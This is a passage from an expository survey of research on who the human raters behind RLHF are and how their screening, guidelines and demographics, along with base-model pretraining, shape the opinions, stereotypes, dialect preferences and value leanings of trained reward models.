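Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data supplier. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive passages and ranking answers, and how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts. Candidates also named the groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. Coyne reports that agreement below 75% counted against candidates but didn't automatically exclude them.

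Coyne classifies this project as an extension of the developer's judgement, and the team agreed, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Coyne also criticises the question about recognising offensive speech because it seems to treat raters as independent evidence. That criticism looks too strong, because Coyne accepts that a developer's own standard can be "whatever the community finds offensive", in which case it makes sense to hire people who know what various groups find offensive. The team's stated aim in recruiting fits this well.

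*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) reprints the results of a voluntary survey of these contractors. Of those who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none were 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The percentages match a survey with 18 or 19 respondents, so more than half of the contractors are probably missing, and the 17% who were American were three people. The paper also describes the raters as almost half American, which the survey results contradict.

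Even a survey of every rater can be a poor guide to whose choices a model learns from, because some raters may supply much more data than others. In *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. A survey of all 56 could look well balanced even if those five had similar backgrounds.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers. These raters didn't take the screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training raters. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers doesn't seem to have made them agree more with one another, though the two groups may have judged different material.

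The team also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the models hadn't just memorised individual raters' habits. But all the raters had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the small drop doesn't show that the models would predict the public's choices equally well.

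### Guidelines, prompts and discarded answers

According to González Barman and colleagues, OpenAI's written guidelines gave raters examples, classing a description of a common home-made bomb as highly harmful and a defence of Stalin's precautions against his enemies as potentially harmful. Raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. At one stage raters also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

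Raters also followed different guidelines for training and evaluation. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could therefore have preferred the joke about Scots when producing training data, because the user had asked for something funny, and marked it down in the final evaluation without changing their opinion of it.

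Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its early work. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), the company hired raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later Upwork, and didn't filter them by agreement. It mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well. Coyne reads this as treating raters as evidence. If so, the evidence came from a limited crowd, since all the raters lived in the United States and 68% were white. Anthropic also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the raters' judgements less independent.

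Raters' preferences about a kind of joke can't directly affect the reward model unless somebody asks for that kind of joke. OpenAI took most of its prompts from people trying out its models on a test interface, with a limit of 200 per user. More than 96% of the data was in English. Raters had to guess what these users wanted, and skipped requests that were very unclear. Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages to the model, so the same people chose the subjects and judged the replies. They knew what their own requests meant, but their interests also limited what the model was trained on.

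Finally, the developer decides which answers to keep. OpenAI let raters rank responses as equal, then left those ties out of the training pairs. Anthropic left out ties and the weakest preferences. Suppose 50 of 100 raters find two jokes equally offensive, 30 prefer the first and 20 prefer the second. Without the ties, the first joke wins 60% of the remaining comparisons, and the training data no longer includes the half of raters who saw no difference. This misleads a developer who wants to know what the community thinks, though it matters little to one who has its own policy.

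### How much do guidelines leave open?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure "alignment discretion", their term for the freedom raters have when principles don't settle a case. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism and sexism, from an earlier project that consulted the public. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

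If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the rater has nothing left to decide. But if principles conflict, or none of them favours either response, the choice is up to the rater. Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. For two principles $c$ and $c'$, the researchers calculated

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}=P(\text{rater sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ favour different responses})$$

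Suppose that avoiding racism conflicts with protecting free speech in 100 pairs, and raters side with avoiding racism in 80 of them, a proportion of 0.8. The researchers fitted a weight to each principle using the logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for responses. In this example, the two principles' weights would differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

In Anthropic's harmlessness data, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little weight to helpfulness and free speech, which makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. Raters did not follow any single principle every time it conflicted with another.

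More surprisingly, when the principles agreed on the better response, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In the second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of cases when giving an overall preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is harsh, because neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so raters couldn't have been disobeying this list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required. For example, it might classify a joke as prejudiced when a rater recognizes that the joke mocks the prejudice.

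Some of the choices were probably mistakes. When the principles agreed, two reward models the researchers fine-tuned on Anthropic's data went against them in only about 22% of cases, less often than the raters whose choices they had learned from. A model can't easily learn slips that follow no pattern, though it can learn a shared preference that the principles leave out.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every comparison as an act of interpretation, in which the rater decides what vague principles mean for one case and which should take priority. On that view, longer guidelines can't eliminate raters' discretion. Whether a developer should try to reduce it depends on their role. Worked examples help raters who are meant to apply company policy, but they would defeat the purpose of a panel that is supposed to decide for itself.

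### What developers disclose now

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind recent models. Chalkidis examined public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, including the August 2025 documents for GPT-5. OpenAI had published nothing further about hiring or screening raters since InstructGPT. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside platforms that engage and manage its data workers. For Gemini, Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference data.

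The developers all aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but Chalkidis found that they rarely specify which should take priority when these conflict. They may well have detailed private guidelines, but outsiders can't tell from the public documents which of Coyne's roles the raters have.

This secrecy makes it easier to shift responsibility. A company could defend an offensive joke by saying that independent raters had approved it, even though it had chosen those raters for agreeing with its staff. Coyne warns that the raters may then appear responsible while the company keeps most of the control.

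### A panel chosen by lot

Stiennon and colleagues argued in 2020 that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. Twenty-one of their own raters answered a voluntary survey, and these respondents were disproportionately white and American.

Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit more widely for PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples designed to resemble the British and American populations. Each participant completed a survey about themselves, so researchers can link ratings to the people who gave them. Participants also wrote their own messages, and Kirk and colleagues found that different groups tended to raise different topics, so recruiting more widely changes the topics in a dataset as well as the ratings.

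*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used PRISM to test sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The panel has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age and education. The LEXIMIN algorithm picks a lottery over panels that meet these quotas. It maximises the chance of selection for the person least likely to be chosen, then for the second least likely, and so on.

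Suppose a pool contains eight people under 45 and two older people, and a panel of four needs two from each group. Both older people are certain to be selected, and each younger person has a chance of one in four. Sana and colleagues either drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices, or kept everyone and weighted them by their chance of selection:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

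Here $k$ is the size of the panel, $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s chance of selection, and $L_i$ is the average loss over that person's comparisons. In the example, the two older people together get as much weight as the eight younger ones. Averaging each person's loss also keeps people who made more comparisons from having more influence.

The researchers set quotas for seven characteristics of American adults and drew a panel of 145. They trained Llama models with DPO on this panel's choices, on the weighted data, on all the data without weights, and on PRISM's own American sample. They also kept an untrained copy for comparison.

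The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write in a separate project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and repeatedly ranked the five models' answers. The panel-trained model came first, followed by the models trained on the American sample, the weighted data and all the data, with the untrained model last. The order was the same for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

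For the largest models, answers from the panel-trained model beat those from the model trained on all the data 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model's answers did so only 52.0% of the time. This comparison raises a problem for Sana and colleagues' conclusion that demographic representation brings a model closer to the values of a representative public. They prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. If demographic balance were the main cause of the improvement, the weighted model should have done about as well as a model trained on a typical panel.

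The larger gain may be partly due to which 145 people were drawn, since the researchers tested only one panel. It may also come from the training, because the panel supplied about a tenth as many comparisons as the full dataset and the model was trained on each one about 20 times instead of twice. When the researchers shortened the training so that the models changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same. But they didn't train on 145 people chosen without quotas, which would be the most useful comparison. Even the weighted model's small advantage could come from giving each person an equal say before weighting, which the training on all the data didn't do.

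The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM from the United States. The others matched American proportions for characteristics such as age and religion, but a 30-year-old Catholic in Britain may not find the same jokes offensive as an American Catholic does.

### What demographic representation can secure

A representative sample can correct known imbalances. If young graduates find the joke harmless and older people don't, a pool of mostly young graduates will give a misleading estimate of public opinion, and quotas or weights will improve the estimate. They help only with differences connected to characteristics the developer measures. Sana and colleagues set a quota for each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of older people but very few older women.

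Representation also doesn't keep a minority from being outvoted. Suppose Scots make up 8% of the population, so a representative panel of 100 includes eight of them. If six of the eight find the joke offensive, along with five of the other 92 members, only 11% of the panel objects, and the joke passes even though most of the Scots objected.

Coyne distinguishes representation from diversity, which means including a wide range of people whatever their share of the population. A developer who wants to discover why a joke might hurt someone needs diversity. Scots are 8% of the population, so a random panel of 12 would have a 37% chance of including none, and it makes sense to recruit some deliberately. To estimate public opinion, the developer can then reduce their weight to 8%. If the panel has authority, giving Scots extra votes is a political decision that sampling theory can't justify.

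Somebody must also choose which population the raters should represent. González Barman and colleagues ask whether developers should represent the whole world or only part of it, and whether raters with sexist views should count. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a limit on acceptable values, which is reasonable, but the limit's moral force doesn't come from the sample of raters. A better sample also won't give raters settled opinions or stop the wording of a question from influencing their answers.

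A panel does not gain power over the developer by resembling the public. PRISM's participants rated replies in their own conversations, and nobody asked them to decide how a system should treat other people. Their ratings can be evidence of what people like them prefer. To give such a panel authority, a developer would have to tell its members what they were deciding and commit in advance to following their decisions, even ones it disliked.

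## Whose opinions do trained reward models favour?

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can test it on questions that no rater judged and compare the results with surveys of the public. Such tests are useful because even with a full record of who the raters were, researchers wouldn't know what the model had learned from them.

### From scores to opinions

The Oxford computer scientist Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, uses multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One asks how likely people think it is that robots or computers will do their type of work within 30 years. Elle gives the reward model the question with one of the four choices as the answer, records the score, and repeats this for the other choices. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. For question $q$, the share of choice $c$ is

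$$D_M(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Suppose the four scores are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares the resulting shares with the answers of two invented groups.

| Answer | Score | Reward model | Clerks | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely happen | 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Probably happen | 2 | 53% | 70% | 30% |
| Probably not happen | 1 | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Definitely not happen | 0 | 7% | 5% | 20% |

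For choices with a natural order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and by how many steps, to turn one column into the other. It equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The reward model's running totals are 20%, 73% and 93%, and the clerks' are 10%, 80% and 95%, so the distance is about $0.10+0.07+0.02=0.19$. With $N$ choices the largest possible distance is $N-1$, and the alignment score is

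$$A=1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions. Here the reward model scores 0.94 with the clerks and 0.88 with the nurses, so its "opinion" is closer to the clerks'.

This result depends on the unit of the scores. Dividing all four scores by 4 keeps the answers in the same order but lowers alignment with the clerks to 0.82 and raises alignment with the nurses to 0.96. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0.78 with the clerks and 0.97 with the nurses. The unit partly reflects how consistently raters chose, so a reward model trained on less consistent choices will tend to look closer to groups whose members are divided. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, avoid the problem by comparing reward models only by which of two texts they score higher.

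### Seven reward models and the public

Elle tested seven open reward models from 2023 on two datasets. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. PRISM is the international collection of rated conversations. Its choices have no natural order, so Elle measured alignment there with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is based on how much a single answer reveals about which of two distributions it came from.

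On PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from Peking University, to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's reward model based on Pythia. Alignment varied far more between reward models than between demographic groups. Elle suggests that more capable models might align better overall, but the lowest- and highest-scoring models both had about 7 billion parameters. The difference could also come from the unit of the scores.

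The reward models agreed more about which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, Elle ranked the groups by alignment for each reward model and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was higher for groups defined by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80) than by education (0.42) or ethnicity (0.30). For American citizenship it was 0.05. With two groups and seven models, this means that five models matched one group better and two matched the other. Agreement on PRISM was weaker, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the characteristic.

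Elle reports that the reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 and supporters of "other" political parties also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly.

These rankings may partly come from the method. If most of the reward models gave the survey answers similar scores, they would all best match groups whose members disagree with each other, like the nurses in the example. People with strong political views probably answer many questions alike, so they would rank poorly even if the reward models had no political bias. Running the same analysis on an imaginary model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the shared ranking comes from the method.

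The results don't show that a language model trained on these scores would express the views of low-income Southerners. Elle considers the shared ranking of the 60 groups worrying because training depends on relative rather than absolute scores. But these are the scores of answers, and two reward models can rank the groups identically while favouring different answers. The size of the gaps between scores also affects the trained language model.

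### Survey answers are unusual replies

Developers train reward models on replies in conversations, and few of those replies look like the survey answer "Probably happen". The score may therefore reflect how good the phrase sounds as a reply rather than agreement with the opinion it expresses. Refusing to answer is also a reasonable chatbot reply to some survey questions, but Elle left refusals out of the comparison.

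Elle tested whether the layout of the prompt mattered by varying the order, numbering and labels of the choices. The ranking of the answers didn't change significantly, but the test used only one survey question.

Layout and wording had a large effect on the results of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's audit of 27 reward models. One of their tests checks whether a model scores a morally acceptable action higher than a similar but unacceptable one. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, did so in 39% of properly matched pairs with a generic prompt and in 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. An auditor who used only the generic prompt might have concluded that the model preferred immoral conduct. The same mistake could happen with an opinion survey, where it would be harder to detect because there is no correct answer to check against.

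### Stereotypes and personas

Elle also used two tests in which the dataset labels one answer as a stereotype. In BBQ, a short story might describe a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, followed by the question of who planted the bomb. The right answer is that we can't know, unless the story adds that one of them confessed. Beaver never gave that answer the highest score, while a small Pythia-based model tended to prefer it. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

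The second test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped continuation of a sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. UltraRM, the best performer on BBQ, consistently favoured the stereotype. Three weaker models scored all three continuations about equally, including irrelevant ones such as a dog wanting a walk. This is not evidence that they are less biased, because they may not have understood the sentences.

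Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the direction of bias in five stronger reward models depended on the topic. The models generally gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicted the stereotype when a sentence was about race or religion, but they favoured the stereotype when it was about gender or a profession. Averaging over all four topics can give a bias score near zero because these opposite tendencies cancel out. Across 24 models, higher scores on the RewardBench test correlated with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56) and less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). A plausible explanation is that developers and raters paid more attention to race and religion, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test this.

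Elle then tried to steer the scores by adding a persona to the prompt. Some prompts described a person ("I was born as a female"), others told the model to answer as a member of a group, and others gave a survey question about the person with its answer. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's views. The effects were statistically detectable but small, and most models matched the groups better without a persona. On StereoSet, personas made two of the five models tested more likely to favour stereotypes and one less likely.

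This result is evidence against a simple form of personalisation, in which a developer keeps one reward model and describes each user in the prompt. However, these models probably saw few such descriptions in training, so the result is weaker evidence about reward models trained to use them.

### Dialect

A reward model can also disadvantage people because of how they write. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, and used fixed rules to convert all the text from what they call White Mainstream English into AAL. The rules changed the grammar and respelled some words to reflect pronunciation.

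All 17 reward models in the study picked the better reply less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one item, a reward model scored a refusal above a reply that revealed a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

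Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same reply in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English, and every model favoured the mainstream version. On 2,365 pairs of human-written AAL texts and mainstream equivalents, however, six models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, nine scored the AAL versions higher and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which are unusual inputs for a reward model. The automatic conversion may partly explain the first result, since earlier testers had rated its spelling changes only moderately natural (3 out of 5).

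When the user's message was in African American Language (AAL), the models still gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what AAL speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The models' lower accuracy on AAL is easier to criticise, because nobody benefits when the quality of a judgement depends on the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models and think this could be part of the cause, but they didn't train a model on more AAL to check.

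### Love or freedom

Multiple-choice tests cover only the answers a researcher thought to include. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The rankings differed considerably, even though all ten models did well on RewardBench. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom".

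In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this difference came from the base models. They used dictionaries in which psychologists had sorted words by the values they express. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. The researchers asked for the best or the worst thing in 54 ways and compared how the same ten reward models ranked the words.

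Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the greatest thing" than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly regardless of the question. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten best-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

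A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. A high ranking for "loyalty" as both the best and the worst thing doesn't show a coherent value, so those results may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

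### Tracing the lean to the base model

The difference existed before reward model training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models gave to the same words. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. This uses the same idea as DPO, where a policy and its reference model together imply a reward function. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word, the simplest implied reward is $\log q-\log p$. But that ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

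$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Suppose Gemma outputs "love" 80% of the time and Llama 30%. The weighted score multiplies the log ratio of these probabilities by their average, giving $0.55\times\log(0.3/0.8)\approx-0.54$. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a hundred million in Llama has a log ratio of 9.2 but a weighted score of almost zero. "Freedom" had a higher weighted score than "love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

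To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

When the reward models were trained on subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew and had mostly disappeared by about 100,000. But a reward model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even more towards communion than the one based on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the other two. Two existing reward models also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons.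 Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also preserve the base model's leanings.

The researchers trained their reward models with LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Training the whole network might remove more of the difference. A smaller difference also doesn't prove that the scores have moved towards the raters' views, because nobody measured how these raters weigh freedom against love.

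### Values that no rater supplied

Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that test whether people care more about achievement or friendship. On such questions, the reward model has to extrapolate from what the base model learned about language. Its scores therefore partly reflect values that don't come from any rater in the dataset. Those values still come from people, who wrote most of the pretraining text, but nobody asked those writers what makes a good chatbot reply.

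The base model can also influence the result twice, through the reward model and through the policy, because the policy usually starts from a language model too. Suppose raters are indifferent between "freedom" and "love", and the reference model outputs "freedom" twice as often. A neutral reward model would leave that ratio unchanged. But if the reward model comes from the same family and scores "freedom" 0.5 higher, the ideal policy with $\beta=0.5$ outputs it about 5.4 times as often as "love". The KL penalty can't correct this, because it only keeps the policy close to the reference model.

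*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) also found a left-leaning bias in reward models that weren't trained on raters' preferences. The researchers used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using scientific facts, encyclopaedia claims and similar material. These models favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, even after the researchers removed the little political content they found in the training data.

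Left-leaning statements did especially well on climate, energy and trade unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation. To check whether wording could explain the lean, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model whose only input was short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern for one dataset, which language models had written, but not for the other three. The researchers leave the cause open. The base models may have learned to associate certain political positions with factual writing, or GPT-3.5, which wrote the test statements, may have made one side sound more factual.

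The experiment shows that a reward model's political lean is not enough evidence to conclude that its raters were left-wing. Raters may still have contributed to the lean of the three ordinary models, whose scores are on a different scale.

### Which studies can identify the source?

A reward model's measured preference for certain opinions could come from the base model, the raters, their guidelines or the responses they compared. To isolate one source, a researcher has to change it and keep the others fixed.

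| Possible source | What to change | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Train different base models on the same comparisons | Christian and colleagues' controlled training |
| Raters | Have different people judge the same pairs under the same instructions | Fulay and colleagues remove raters' preferences but don't compare raters |
| Guidelines | Give similar raters different instructions for the same pairs | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments with a delivery game |
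| Sampled responses | Give the same raters different responses to the same prompts | None of these audits |

Elle, Mire and colleagues, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez all audited finished reward models, which differ in several of these ways at once. A developer can use such audits to avoid a particular model, but not to decide whether to hire other raters or choose another base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests newer reward models from the developer Skywork that share a training pipeline but have different base models. That design would suit an opinion survey well, but the study mainly uses questions about reasoning and knowledge.

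Christian and colleagues also compared two preference datasets and found that the choice of dataset made little difference to the gap between Llama and Gemma. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the responses, since the datasets may differ in both. The sortition experiment with PRISM has a similar limitation, because participants had written their own prompts, so changing whose choices trained the model also changed the subjects and replies.

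The choice of sampled responses can give a reward model a bias that no rater holds. The earlier study by Christian and colleagues found that some reward models gave very low scores to words for Black people, Jews and gay people, and suggested that harmlessness training might be responsible. If such words appear mostly in abusive replies, and raters reject those replies for the abuse, a reward model may learn to score the words themselves low. Recruiting more representative raters would not fix this, because they would reject the same replies. A developer would instead need to add acceptable replies that mention these groups, so that the words no longer predict rejection.
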